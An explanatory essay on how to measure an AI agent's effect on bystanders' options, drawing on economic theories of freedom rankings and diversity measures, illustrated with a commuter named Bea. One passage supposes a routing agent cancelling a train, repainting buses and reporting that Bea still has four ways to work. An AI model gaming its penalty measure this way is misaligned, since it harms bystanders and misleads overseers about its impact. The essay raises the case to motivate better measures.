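# How to measure an AI agent's effect on the options open to other people

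## What it means to change someone's options

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Its actions can change what other people are able to do, including bystanders, the people it affects while working for someone else. An agent that books the last table in a restaurant for its user removes an option from everyone else who might have wanted that table. A measure of this effect is a rule for assigning a size to the change, or at least for ranking possible changes from mildest to worst.

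Economists and philosophers have asked since the 1970s when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another, and their examples are mostly budgets, occupations and ways to travel. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm, took up the subject later, through the problem of robots that break things while pursuing a goal. The two groups share few terms, so the terms of each need some explaining.

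### Option sets and rankings

A person's option set is everything they could bring about in a given situation if they chose to. Economists more often call this an "opportunity set" or "menu", and they allow its members to be almost anything. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, for example, mention bundles of commodities, political candidates and lawful activities.

An option belongs in a person's set only if they could actually get it. The economist Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, contrasted this "positive" view of freedom with a "negative" one, which considers only interference by other people or the state. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low, though nobody stopped them from seeking better work, still has their negative freedom but cannot eat well. Sen went on to describe options by what a person can do or be, their capability set, because two people with identical bicycles can differ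 greatly in how well they get about. On the positive view, an agent can shrink someone's set without forbidding anything, by using up what the person needed. Sen also allowed that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may be especially bad, even if the overall options stay much the same, and comparing the sets before and after does not measure that extra wrong.

A freedom ranking is a rule for deciding which of two option sets gives a person at least as much freedom as the other. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of the economic work, Foster (2010) requires such a rule to meet two conditions. Every set must give at least as much freedom as itself, and if A gives at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A must give at least as much as C. The rule doesn't have to rank every pair. Under the most cautious ranking, set inclusion, A gives at least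 as much freedom as B only when A contains every option in B. A person who can take a train or a bus then has at least as much freedom as a person who can take only the train. Set inclusion does not rank a set containing only a train against a set containing a bus and a bicycle.

Economists choose axioms that a ranking of option sets by freedom must satisfy, then work out which rankings satisfy them all. A typical axiom is monotonicity, which means that adding an option to a set never lowers freedom. This is reasonable when people choose for themselves and deciding takes little effort. But Foster imagines a person who picks the menu while a mortal enemy picks the item from it. Adding items can then only make things worse, because each one gives the enemy another chance to do harm. A stricter version of monotonicity, on which every added option raises freedom, is much easier to dispute because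 it applies to worthless options too.

Axioms that look mild individually can be very strong together. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms, the one that ranks sets of options by number alone. They themselves called that principle naive. Anyone who dislikes the result has to say which of the three axioms to give up. Much of the method's use is in turning a vague unease about a ranking into a disagreement about one condition.

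Removing options is only one way to interfere with someone's choice. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have barred her from her favourite job, civil engineering, as unsuitable for women. Or a village chieftain may have pressured her into adopting his preferences, or an official may have made the choice for her. A measure based on option sets suits the first case, but it can entirely miss the chieftain's pressure, which may change what Jill wants while leaving every job open to her.

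### Agents, rewards and side effects

Most AI work on this subject borrows the framework of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out the standard version. A state is a description of the world at one moment. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, possibly with some element of chance, and a reward function attaches a number to that step. A policy is a rule for which action to take in which state. The value function of a policy then gives, for each state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards:

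V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here s is the state, E stands for the expected value, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step adds 8.1 to the value of the present state. The optimal value function is the same quantity for an agent that follows the best possible policy. A Q-value is a close relative, which fixes the first action as well as the starting state. An episode of AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, has a plain gloss on Q-values: they show how well an agent can achieve its goals. (Reinforcement learning also has a technical use of the word "option", for a ready-made skill. Here the word keeps its everyday meaning.)

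An optimal value function depends on a person's options, but it reflects only the best plan those options allow. Two states with the same best plan have the same optimal value, even if one offers a dozen other plans and the other offers none.

An agent can cause trouble for bystanders because of what its reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to avoid disturbing the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny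 gain on its task. A change that the agent causes but its task did not call for is known as a side effect.

The broken vases in this literature are examples of side effects, which matter because they can harm people. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the economists' term for harms to people outside a transaction. They add, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The proxy has some basis because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help.

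The amount of physical change an agent causes is only a loose proxy for its effect on other people's options. In a simulated workshop built by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent can take a tool from the shed and carry it around for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. Nothing breaks and very little physically changes, but other workers who need the tool have to wait or go without. Conversely, a lot of dust can move around an empty warehouse without reducing what anyone can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that several earlier methods for avoiding side effects considered only how an agent's actions affected its own future abilities, which is even further removed from the effect on other people.

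To say that an agent had an effect, we also need something to compare the outcome with. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, split the problem into three parts: a default world, a measure of how far the actual world differs from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. The default world is the baseline. It might be the world as the agent found it or the world in which the agent does nothing, and the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a city plans to close a cycle path on Monday and an agent closes it on Sunday. If the baseline is the world as it was on Saturday, the agent has removed the path, but if the baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing, it has removed only one day's cycling. Cyclists lose the same path under either baseline, but the choice determines how much of the loss we attribute to the agent. A poor baseline can also cause harm. As Amodei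 and colleagues observe, an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist changes that other people make, and so it will take options away.

### Two reasons to care about options

Options help people get what they want. If that is the only reason to care about them, a set of options is worth exactly what the person gets from it. Sen shows that in standard economics, a consumer's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods the consumer can afford, is valued by the one bundle the consumer picks. Removing all the other bundles therefore counts as no loss, even though it leaves the consumer with no choice.

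Sen thought that this left something out, because choosing may itself be part of a good life. His best-known example is the difference between fasting and starving. Two people may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If someone takes the food away, that person can no longer fast, only starve, though the amount eaten has not changed. In Sen's notation, x/S means choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T, the person may still choose x, but they now have x/T, which may be worth less.

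Removing options a person would not have chosen can change what they choose. Sen describes a reader who prefers *The Times* to every other newspaper and to reading none. The government then forbids all the others, and the reader, unwilling to read *The Times* under compulsion, turns to another paper or to none. This is inconsistent under a common axiom of rational choice, which requires a person who picks an option from a large set to pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Sen replies that reading *The Times* by choice differs from reading it by decree, so the reader is not being inconsistent.

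Sen's argument from fasting is persuasive that some alternatives matter, but it gives little reason to think that their number does. Someone who fasts needs food within reach. It is much less clear that they need forty brands of it, or that their fast loses anything when a shop stops stocking one. One could accept all of Sen's claims here and still think that many lost options do not matter.

Options can also be worth keeping because it is uncertain which one a person will want. This reason is about getting what one wants, though it can look like a case for choice in itself. Foster argues that if everybody knew Jill would pick civil engineering, the other occupations would add nothing to what she gets. But she may be undecided, and then teaching is worth keeping open in case she turns out to prefer it. Foster compares this with an analysis of flexibility that the economist David Kreps published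 in 1979. Outsiders rarely know exactly what someone else wants, so in practice this reason and Sen's will often support keeping the same options open. The two reasons differ when there is no uncertainty, because a person who would still object to Jill losing jobs she was never going to take values choice for its own sake.

### A commuter with four options

Bea can go to work by red bus, blue bus, train or bicycle. How much she values each journey depends on which of two equally likely tastes she has.

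| Option | Worth under taste A | Worth under taste B |
|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 6 | 4 |
| Blue bus | 6 | 4 |
| Train | 10 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 8 |

A routing agent is about to change the city's transport network on behalf of someone else. Bea is a bystander. She will know her own taste when she sets out in the morning, but the agent does not know it. For a baseline, suppose that all four options would have continued without the agent. It can do one of these things:

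1. End the blue bus, so that Bea has the red bus, the train and the bicycle.
2. End the bicycle route, so that she has the two buses and the train.
3. End the train, so that she has the two buses and the bicycle.
4. Leave only the train.

Set inclusion only partly settles which change is worst for Bea. Leaving only the train takes away both the blue bus and the bicycle, so anyone who accepts monotonicity must agree that it leaves her with no more freedom than ending either of those alone. Set inclusion leaves every other comparison open.

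The blue bus was one of her four options, just as the train was, but many people will feel that ending it hardly matters, since the red bus is worth just as much to her under either taste. Someone who thinks that every lost option is a loss of freedom will want to know why this one should count for less. One possible reason is that the two buses are nearly the same thing, and another is that she can do equally well without the blue one. Both reasons apply to the buses, but only the second would apply to a concert and a dinner that she happened to enjoy equally.

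People may disagree about whether losing the train or losing the bicycle is worse for Bea. The train has the highest figure in the table, which may make its loss seem more serious. But without the bicycle, Bea depends on public transport whatever her taste, and someone who cares about variety may think this narrows her options more. The train and the bicycle are each her favourite under one taste and worthless under the other, so whichever one she loses, there is an even chance that she would not have used it.

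If Bea has taste B, leaving her only the train harms her badly, because the one journey she can still make is worth nothing to her. If she has taste A, she rides the train as she would have anyway. Someone who cared only about what Bea gets, and was sure that she had taste A, would think it worse to end the train and keep the other three options. Sen's example of the person who fasts suggests a different view, on which Bea's situation has changed even if she has taste A, because she used to choose the train over other options and now has no alternative.

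Some of these disagreements may be about value rather than freedom. Sen warned against confusing how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom matters to their well-being. *Freedom and Opportunity*, an article in *Political Studies*, goes further and argues that measures which weigh the quality of options differ in their moral standards for what makes an option good, not in their idea of freedom. On that view, two people could agree that losing the blue bus would leave Bea exactly as free as losing the train, and still disagree about which service the agent should leave running.

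## Counting options: the theorem of Pattanaik and Xu

The simplest way to measure what Bea loses is to count the journeys she has left. Pattanaik and Xu derived this counting rule from their three axioms. Hardly anyone who has thought about the two buses would choose it, so the axioms need examining.

### The three axioms

Let A ≽ B mean that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B that it gives more, and A ~ B that the two give the same amount. Every set is finite and contains at least one option. The philosopher van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, sets out the axioms as follows:

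- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with a single option has no choice at all, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets, or taking it away again, leaves their order unchanged.

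The ranking must also be transitive, as any freedom ranking must, but it need not rank every pair of sets.

### The proof

Bea's four journeys show how the argument works. The no-choice axiom gives {train} ~ {blue bus}. Independence lets us add the red bus to both sides, so {train, red bus} ~ {blue bus, red bus}.

Comparing two pairs with no option in common takes one more step. Adding the bicycle to both sides of {train} ~ {red bus} gives {train, bicycle} ~ {red bus, bicycle}. Adding the red bus to both sides of {bicycle} ~ {blue bus} gives {red bus, bicycle} ~ {red bus, blue bus}. By transitivity, {train, bicycle} ~ {red bus, blue bus}, so all pairs tie.

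The comparison of three options with two starts from strict monotonicity, which gives {red bus, train} ≻ {red bus}. By independence, adding the bicycle to both sets preserves the order, so {red bus, train, bicycle} ≻ {red bus, bicycle}. The order stays strict because independence also works in reverse, so if the larger sets tied, the smaller ones would too. Since all pairs tie, these three options give more freedom than any pair.

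Foster extends the argument to sets of any size by induction. He proves a claim for sets of one option, then shows that if it holds for sets of n options, it also holds for sets of n + 1.

1. Sets of equal size tie. The no-choice axiom covers sets of one option. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and take any A and B with n + 1 options each. If they share an option c, remove it from both. The remainders have n options each, so they tie, and by independence A and B tie too. If A and B share nothing, pick a from A and b from B, and let C be the set B with b replaced by a. C shares a with A, so A ~ C. C also shares all its other options with B, so C ~ B. By transitivity, A ~ B.
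2. An extra option always adds freedom. Take any set B, an option x outside it and an option b inside it. Strict monotonicity gives {b, x} ≻ {b}. Now add the other members of B to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves the order at each step, and the last step gives B ∪ {x} ≻ B.
3. Larger sets beat smaller ones. If A has more options than B, choose a subset C of A that is the same size as B. Then C ~ B by step 1. Putting the rest of A's options back one at a time adds freedom each time, by step 2, so A ≻ C. Hence A ≻ B.

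Any ranking that satisfies the axioms therefore orders sets by size, and it ranks every pair even though no axiom requires this. The counting rule satisfies all three axioms because all single-option sets have size 1, a set of two options is larger than a set of one, and adding 1 to both sizes doesn't change their order.

Bea starts with 4 options. Ending any one of the blue bus, the bicycle route or the train leaves her with 3, and ending all but the train leaves her with 1. Under the counting rule, the first three changes are therefore equally bad and the last is worse. The theorem yields only this order, so it does not imply that losing three options is three times as bad as losing one.

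The count also treats each option as either fully available or gone. Foster reports the economist Walter Bossert's criticism that the theorem ignores uncertainty and assumes that people fully control what they get. If the routing agent kept all four services but made the blue bus so unreliable that it came only every other morning, Bea's count would stay at 4. Foster suggests that each option could belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, and that one could add up these degrees, but he only conjectures the axioms for such a rule.

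### Which axiom to give up

According to van Hees, Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility theorem, a proof that conditions which look acceptable separately are not acceptable together. They did not intend it as an argument for counting, and thought independence was the condition to drop. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes their complaint that independence ignores how "close" or similar the options are.

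Their example has a train, a blue car and a red car. If a train alone and a blue car alone give equal freedom, then by independence a train and a red car give no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. This is the same step that equated {train, red bus} with {blue bus, red bus} above. The step seems wrong because a red car adds a good deal to a train and very little to a blue car. Independence does not allow what an option adds to depend on what the person already has.

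Foster has a different objection to independence. He accepts that adding the same option to two sets should never reverse their order, and calls this half of the axiom fundamental to the notion of freedom. But he objects to the other half, which requires that removing a shared option also preserve the order. Suppose Bea is certain to have taste A. Someone who judges sets by what Bea gets from them will rank {train, blue bus} and {train, bicycle} equally, since she takes the train either way. Removing the train breaks the tie, because the bus is worth 6 to her and the bicycle nothing.

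Foster proves that if we keep only the adding half, and require only that a second option never lowers freedom, every remaining ranking counts options up to some limit and ignores any beyond it. With a limit of two, Bea is as free with two journeys as with four. But these rankings still treat a second bus the same as a train, because the car example also contradicts the adding half. A blue car alone gives at least as much freedom as a train alone, so after adding a red car to each, the two cars should give at least as much freedom as the train and the car. Ranking trains above cars doesn't help, because the same problem then arises in reverse with two trains and a car. People who care about near-duplicates should therefore object to Foster's supposedly undisputed half of independence. A later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu counts groups of similar options instead.

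Strict monotonicity is easier to attack, but giving it up achieves less. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option "essential" to a set if removing it would reduce freedom, and they show that their own ranking becomes the counting rule when every option is essential to every set that contains it. That condition is hard to accept if some options are worthless. Yet Foster shows that if we weaken strict monotonicity so that adding a second option may leave freedom unchanged, and keep the other two axioms, the only new ranking this allows is the trivial one, on which all sets give equal freedom.

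Sen's best-known objection to counting, that three awful options do not give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones, targets the no-choice axiom. Van Hees reads Sen as objecting to the whole framework because it neglects preferences. Klemisch-Ahlert makes a similar point with single options. One option guarantees good nutrition and the basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. She thinks the two should not rank equally even when each is the only option available. If she is right, the induction has no starting point.

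Klemisch-Ahlert shows what becomes possible without the no-choice axiom. Give each option x a weight α(x) greater than zero, and compare sets by their totals:

A ≽ B exactly when Σ α(x) over the options in A ≥ Σ α(x) over the options in B

Every ranking of this form satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, and the counting rule is the case where all the weights are equal. If an excellent option has a weight of 10 and an awful one has a weight of 1, three excellent options rank above three awful ones, by 30 to 3, but eleven awful options still rank above a single excellent one. Weights also don't solve the problem of the second bus. A low weight for the blue bus makes its loss minor while the red bus is running, but the weight stays low if the red bus stops and the blue one becomes Bea's only bus.

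So the objections from quality and similarity require different fixes, and someone can accept one objection without accepting the other. Foster attributes the theorem's result mainly to the no-choice axiom. He thinks that counting is natural when we know only that the options are distinct, but that anyone who knows a person's preferences and still ignores them should explain why. Rankings based on preferences are meant to use that knowledge.

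### Measuring freedom without valuing options

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe a case in which x is better than y, yet {x} and {y} tie. They regard this as a possible result if sets are ranked only by the freedom of choice they offer, and not by how desirable the final choice is. On this view, Sen's three awful options give as much freedom as the three excellent ones, but that freedom is worth less.

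The philosopher Ian Carter has defended this kind of measure. He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value that does not come from being free to do any particular thing. A newly released prisoner may be delighted to be free without having anything specific in mind to do. People are also, like Jill, unsure what they will want later. And liberals want the state to stay neutral between ideas of a good life, so they are badly placed to decide which options are worth having. Carter thinks that if we weighted options by their value, we would be measuring that value instead of freedom.

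Van Hees also distinguishes the extent of freedom from its value. Ryan's *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012) does the same, and places the counting rule among the measures of extent. This distinction answers Sen's objection insofar as it concerns the meaning of "freedom", but a routing agent cannot work out from a measure of extent alone how much each loss matters to Bea.

Carter's starting point is a formula from another philosopher, Hillel Steiner:

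freedom = F / (F + U)

F is the number of actions a person is free to perform, and U is the number they are prevented from performing. If Bea's four journeys were the only actions counted, and ending a service counted as preventing her from using it, her score, F/(F + U), would fall from 1 to 0.75 when she lost any one journey and to 0.25 when she had only the train. Matthew Kramer also measures overall freedom with a ratio.

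Carter adds that the count should cover sets of actions that a person could perform together. Suppose Bea can take the train to work and can also collect a parcel on the way. She can do both, only one (in two ways), or neither, which makes four possibilities. If an agent moves the parcel to a depot far from the railway, she can still do either thing but no longer both. The number of separate actions open to her is still two, but the number of combinations falls from four to three, so only the second count reflects her loss. Economists can get the same result by treating each option as a complete plan, so that "train and parcel" is one option and "train only" is another. Among the choices to make before ranking anything, Ryan includes whether options are whole courses of life that exclude each other or freedoms that a person can enjoy together.

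### How finely to divide the options

To count options, we need to know how to tell them apart. A driver who signals a turn by hand extends an arm, puts it out of the window and signals. The philosopher Alvin Goldman counts these as three acts, while Donald Davidson counts them as one act under three descriptions. If every true description counts as a separate act, anyone may have infinitely many options, which would make Steiner's ratio meaningless.

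Carter follows Davidson and identifies acts with bodily movements. He divides space and time into small units so that the number of possible movements is finite, and gives a movement more weight when its foreseeable effects occupy more space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another cannot, clapping adds more to the first person's freedom. Where two acts would produce almost the same events, such as firing the same shot with the left or the right hand, Carter counts the overlap only once. He therefore expects a set of varied options to score higher than a set of very similar ones, although he does not count variety itself as part of freedom.

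This gives a definite count that doesn't depend on what anyone values, but physical size is a strange measure of freedom. A long train ride covers far more space than signing a petition, but few people would conclude that being able to take the ride makes them much freer.

The theorem leaves open what counts as one option, because an option in it can be anything. We could count every sentence a person can say, or only whether they can criticize the government. This choice greatly affects the score. Suppose the red and blue buses each have three morning departures, while the train has one and the bicycle counts as one. The table gives the number of options Bea has left under three descriptions of the same city.

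| Change | Counting services | Counting departures | Counting both buses as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| End the blue bus | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| End the bicycle route | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| End the train | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Leave only the train | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Losing the blue bus is the worst of the three single losses if we count departures, but it doesn't change the number of options if we treat the buses as one option. The verdict on the last change could also be different. If the train had ten departures, leaving only the train would give Bea ten options and ending it would give her seven, so the counting rule would rank leaving her with only the train higher.

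Splitting an option into ten has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of 10. Klemisch-Ahlert proved that all positive weights agree on a comparison only when one set of options contains the other. So leaving only the train is worse than ending the blue bus or the bicycle route, however finely we divide the journeys. Every other comparison in the table depends on how we describe the options.

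Someone has to choose that description, and the obvious way is to ask which differences matter to people. That requires the value judgements that counting was supposed to avoid. If the designers of the routing agent simply picked a list of services and penalized the agent for shortening it, the agent could cancel the train, paint half of the red buses green, and report that Bea still had four ways to get to work.

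## Rankings that reward variety

If a measure treats all buses as one kind of option, the routing agent can't raise its score by painting half of them green. Economists have built several such measures, both to compare option sets and to decide which animal species to protect, since the same mathematics applies to both problems. Some require only a judgment of whether two options are alike, while others require an exact figure for how much they differ.

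### Counting groups of similar options

A decade after their counting theorem, Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, proposed counting groups of similar options instead of individual options. Someone first judges whether the options in each pair are similar. We then sort the set into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in a group are similar to one another. The set's score is the number of these groups, which are called similarity classes.

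If the two buses are the only similar journeys, the class count gives the same scores as counting both buses as one option did. Bea starts with 3 classes, and the four changes, in their original order, leave her with 3, 2, 2 and 1.

The phrase "as few groups as possible" is there because two options can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose two departures are similar if they are at most ten minutes apart. Then 8:00 is similar to 8:10, and 8:10 to 8:20, but 8:00 is not similar to 8:20. The three departures make two groups, and the 8:10 can go in either.

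*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) explains the three axioms that lead to this rule. Under the first, all single options are equally diverse. Under the second, adding an option to a group of mutually similar options increases diversity if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them, and otherwise changes nothing. Under the third, if A is at least as diverse as B, and C is at least as diverse as D, then A and C together are at least as diverse as B and D together. The third axiom applies only when C and D each consist of mutually similar options, the sets being merged don't overlap, and adding C to A increases the smallest possible number of groups. Because the last condition already refers to the number of groups, these axioms give this rule less independent support than the earlier axioms gave the counting rule.

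Any two options count as either similar or not, with no degrees in between. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus make two classes, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, even though the second pair differs more. If no two options are similar, counting classes gives the same result as the counting rule.

### How far apart the extremes are

Klemisch-Ahlert compares sets of options by their range. Each option is a point in a space with one axis for each measurable feature. The range is the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest region that contains them all and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. With only one feature, the range is the interval from the lowest point to the highest.

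Suppose we place Bea's journeys on an axis of price, with the bicycle at 0, both buses at 2 and the train at 5. Her range runs from 0 to 5. Ending the blue bus leaves it unchanged, ending the bicycle route shrinks it to 2 to 5, and ending the train shrinks it to 0 to 2. But if the axis is minutes of exercise, with 5 for a bus, 10 for the train and 40 for the bicycle, ending the train doesn't change her range, because the train lies between the buses and the bicycle.

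Van Hees objects that range depends only on the extremes. If people may voice only the most left-wing and most right-wing opinions, letting them voice all the moderate ones too would not increase their range. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that the extreme opinions mainly determine freedom of speech. Van Hees replies that a country that bans only extreme right-wing views would then have less freedom of speech than one that permits only the extremes. This seems a decisive objection to range as a complete measure, although range may still be useful alongside other measures.

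A similar rule requires no axes at all. In Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, the only information is an ordering of pairs, such as that a bicycle differs more from a train than one bus does from another. The paper imposes three axioms:

- One pair of options is at least as diverse as another exactly when its members are at least as dissimilar.
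- A set is at least as diverse as any set it contains.
- Take three sets, B, C and D, with no options in common. If A is at least as diverse as any two of them combined, it is at least as diverse as all three combined. The same holds with "more diverse" in place of "at least as diverse".

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the "maxi-max" rule, which compares sets by their two most dissimilar options. The third axiom is the doubtful one, because applying it repeatedly implies that a set never ranks above a single pair, however many options we add, as long as no two options in the set are as dissimilar as that pair.

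Suppose the bicycle differs equally from the other three journeys, the train differs somewhat less from the buses, and the buses are nearly the same. Under maxi-max, ending the blue bus or the train doesn't lower the ranking of Bea's options, since she keeps the bicycle and a journey equally unlike it. Bervoets and Gravel also discuss a version that breaks ties by the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on. From mildest to most severe, this version ranks the changes as ending the blue bus, ending the train, ending the bicycle route, and leaving only the train. But the most dissimilar pair still has what they call a "veto power", so a train and a bicycle would rank above fifty options that differed from one another slightly less.

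### Adding up distances

To trade the number of differences against their size, we need numerical distances. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built a measure from them for the preservation of species. The distance from an option i to a set is its distance to the nearest member of that set. If S∖i is the set S without i, the diversity of S is

V(S) = max over i in S of [ V(S∖i) + d(i, S∖i) ]

with V = d₀ for any single option. The formula is recursive, because it defines the diversity of a set through the diversity of smaller sets. The starting value d₀ can be any large number that is the same for every option.

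For Bea, let the two buses be 1 apart, the train 5 from either bus, and the bicycle 8 from everything else, and let d₀ be 10. We first take out the blue bus, whose nearest neighbour is the red bus, which adds 1. Next we take out the train, whose nearest neighbour is now the red bus, which adds 5. The bicycle adds 8, and the red bus, left alone, adds 10, for a total of 24. Any other order gives the same total here, so taking the maximum makes no difference.

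Bea's score is 23 without the blue bus, 16 without the bicycle route, 19 without the train, and 10 with only the train. Ending the blue bus lowers her score only a little while the red bus runs, but if the red bus has already gone, it lowers her score from 23 to 18. With the fixed weights in the previous section, the effect of ending the blue bus could not depend on whether the red bus was running.

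The order makes no difference only if the distances form an "ultrametric", meaning that among any three options the two largest distances are equal. Family trees produce such distances. With other distances, different orders can give different totals, and the recursion takes the largest. Bossert and colleagues found a more direct way to compute the same ranking. They repeatedly remove the option closest to the others, breaking ties by the next-closest distance, and add up its distance to its nearest neighbour each time. For Bea this gives 1 + 5 + 8 = 14, which is 24 minus the starting value.

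The measure also extends to options that might not be available. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, calculated the expected diversity of the world's fifteen crane species by weighting the diversity of each possible set of survivors by its probability. By the same method, a blue bus that came only every other morning would give Bea an expected score of 23.5, halfway between her scores with the bus (24) and without it (23). A bicycle route open every other morning would give her 20.

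Protecting the safer of two similar options can raise expected diversity more than protecting the more endangered one. The black crowned crane and the grey crowned crane are close relatives, and both are only distantly related to all other cranes. Weitzman put the black crowned crane's chance of extinction in the wild within fifty years at 19% and the grey's at 6%. If we could lower the grey's chance to 5% by raising the black's to 20%, the chance of losing both would fall from 1.14% to 1%. The chance of keeping both would also fall by 0.14 percentage points, but losing both would end a whole lineage, so the exchange would increase expected diversity.

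### Adding up attributes

Distances describe options two at a time, but a feature can be common to any number of them. In Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, the diversity of a set is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), over every attribute A that some option in S has

Here λ(A) is the nonnegative weight of attribute A. Each attribute counts once, however many options have it. The distance from x to y is the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks.

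The table lists two possible sets of weights for Bea's journeys. Buses and bicycles both use the streets, so they still work when the railway fails. The second set reflects this by giving a weight of 2 to using the streets. It reduces the weight of being a bus by 2 and the weight of the bicycle's own features by 2, so each journey on its own is still worth 10.

| Attribute | Journeys that have it | First weights | Second weights |
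|---|---|---|---|
| Gets her to work | All four | 2 | 2 |
| Public transport | Both buses, train | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the streets | Both buses, bicycle | 0 | 2 |
| Being a bus | Both buses | 4 | 2 |
| Red bus's own features | Red bus | 1 | 1 |
| Blue bus's own features | Blue bus | 1 | 1 |
| Train's own features | Train | 5 | 5 |
| Bicycle's own features | Bicycle | 8 | 6 |

The first weights reproduce the distances used above, and they sum to 24, the same total the recursion gave. The totals match because the attributes form a hierarchy, in which any two are either nested or have no journeys in common. Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity*, a later handbook chapter, that adding each option's distance to its nearest neighbour gives the attribute sum exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy.

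The second weights break the hierarchy, because public transport and street use overlap without either containing the other. The distance between a bus and the bicycle falls from 8 to 6, and the other distances stay the same. The two measures now disagree:

| Change | First weights, both measures | Second weights, recursion | Second weights, attribute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 24 | 22 |
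| End the blue bus | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| End the bicycle route | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| End the train | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Leave only the train | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The extra 2 in the recursion comes from counting the streets twice. When we add a bus to the train and the bicycle, its nearest neighbour is the train, so the recursion counts every feature the bus has that the train lacks. One of those features is using the streets, which was already counted for the bicycle.

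The recursion can therefore make an option add more to the score when there are more alternatives to it. With the second set of distances, adding the train to the red bus alone raises the score by 5, from 10 to 15. Adding it to the red bus and the bicycle raises the score by 7, from 16 to 23. Nehring and Puppe consider this counterintuitive, and it is hard to see why having a bicycle should make the train add more to Bea's variety. In the attribute model, an option can never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, and the train adds 5 to both sets here.

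Sometimes no measure based only on distances between pairs of options can rank sets correctly. Nehring and Puppe describe options by four yes-or-no features, written as strings of 0s and 1s. One set contains 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110, and a second replaces 0110 with 1001. In both sets, any two options differ in exactly two features, so a measure based on pairwise distances has to rank the sets equally. But the first set includes both a 0 and a 1 for every feature, while all four options in the second have a 0 for the second feature. If that feature were wheelchair access, with 0 for none, a person who needed it could use one option in the first set and none in the second.

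### Van Hees's impossibility results

Pattanaik and Xu had blamed the independence axiom for their counting theorem, so a natural repair is to make that axiom sensitive to distance. Van Hees tried to do so. Let D(A, x) be the distance from the option x to the set A. His revised axiom applies whenever x is in neither A nor B:

- If A ~ B, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} exactly when D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x).
- If A ≻ B and D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x), then A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}.

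A new option adds more to a set the further it is from the options already in it. How much it adds depends on how we measure that distance, and the obvious choice is the distance to the nearest member.

This choice leads to a contradiction with as few as four options. Consider trains at 8:00, 8:10, 8:20 and 8:30, with distance measured in minutes. Single options tie, so {8:00} ~ {8:30}. Now add the 8:20, which is 20 minutes from the 8:00 but only 10 from the 8:30. By the revised axiom, {8:00, 8:20} ≻ {8:20, 8:30}. Then add the 8:10, which is 10 minutes from the nearest train in either set, so the order stays the same:

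{8:00, 8:10, 8:20} ≻ {8:10, 8:20, 8:30}

But we could have added the 8:10 first and the 8:20 second. The same reasoning then gives {8:10, 8:20, 8:30} ≻ {8:00, 8:10, 8:20}, which contradicts the first ranking.

Van Hees shows that using the furthest member instead of the nearest fails in much the same way, and that a weighted mix of the two fails under a somewhat stronger version of the axiom. He attributes these failures to ignoring the members in between. Adding up the distances to all the members gives a consistent but strange ranking, because a near-duplicate can add more than a more distinct option. If Bea has trains at 8:00 and 9:00, a new train at 7:59 adds more than one at 8:30, since its distances from the existing trains total 1 + 61 = 62 minutes rather than 30 + 30 = 60. If we also require that a near-duplicate never add more than an option well away from all the others, the contradiction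 returns.

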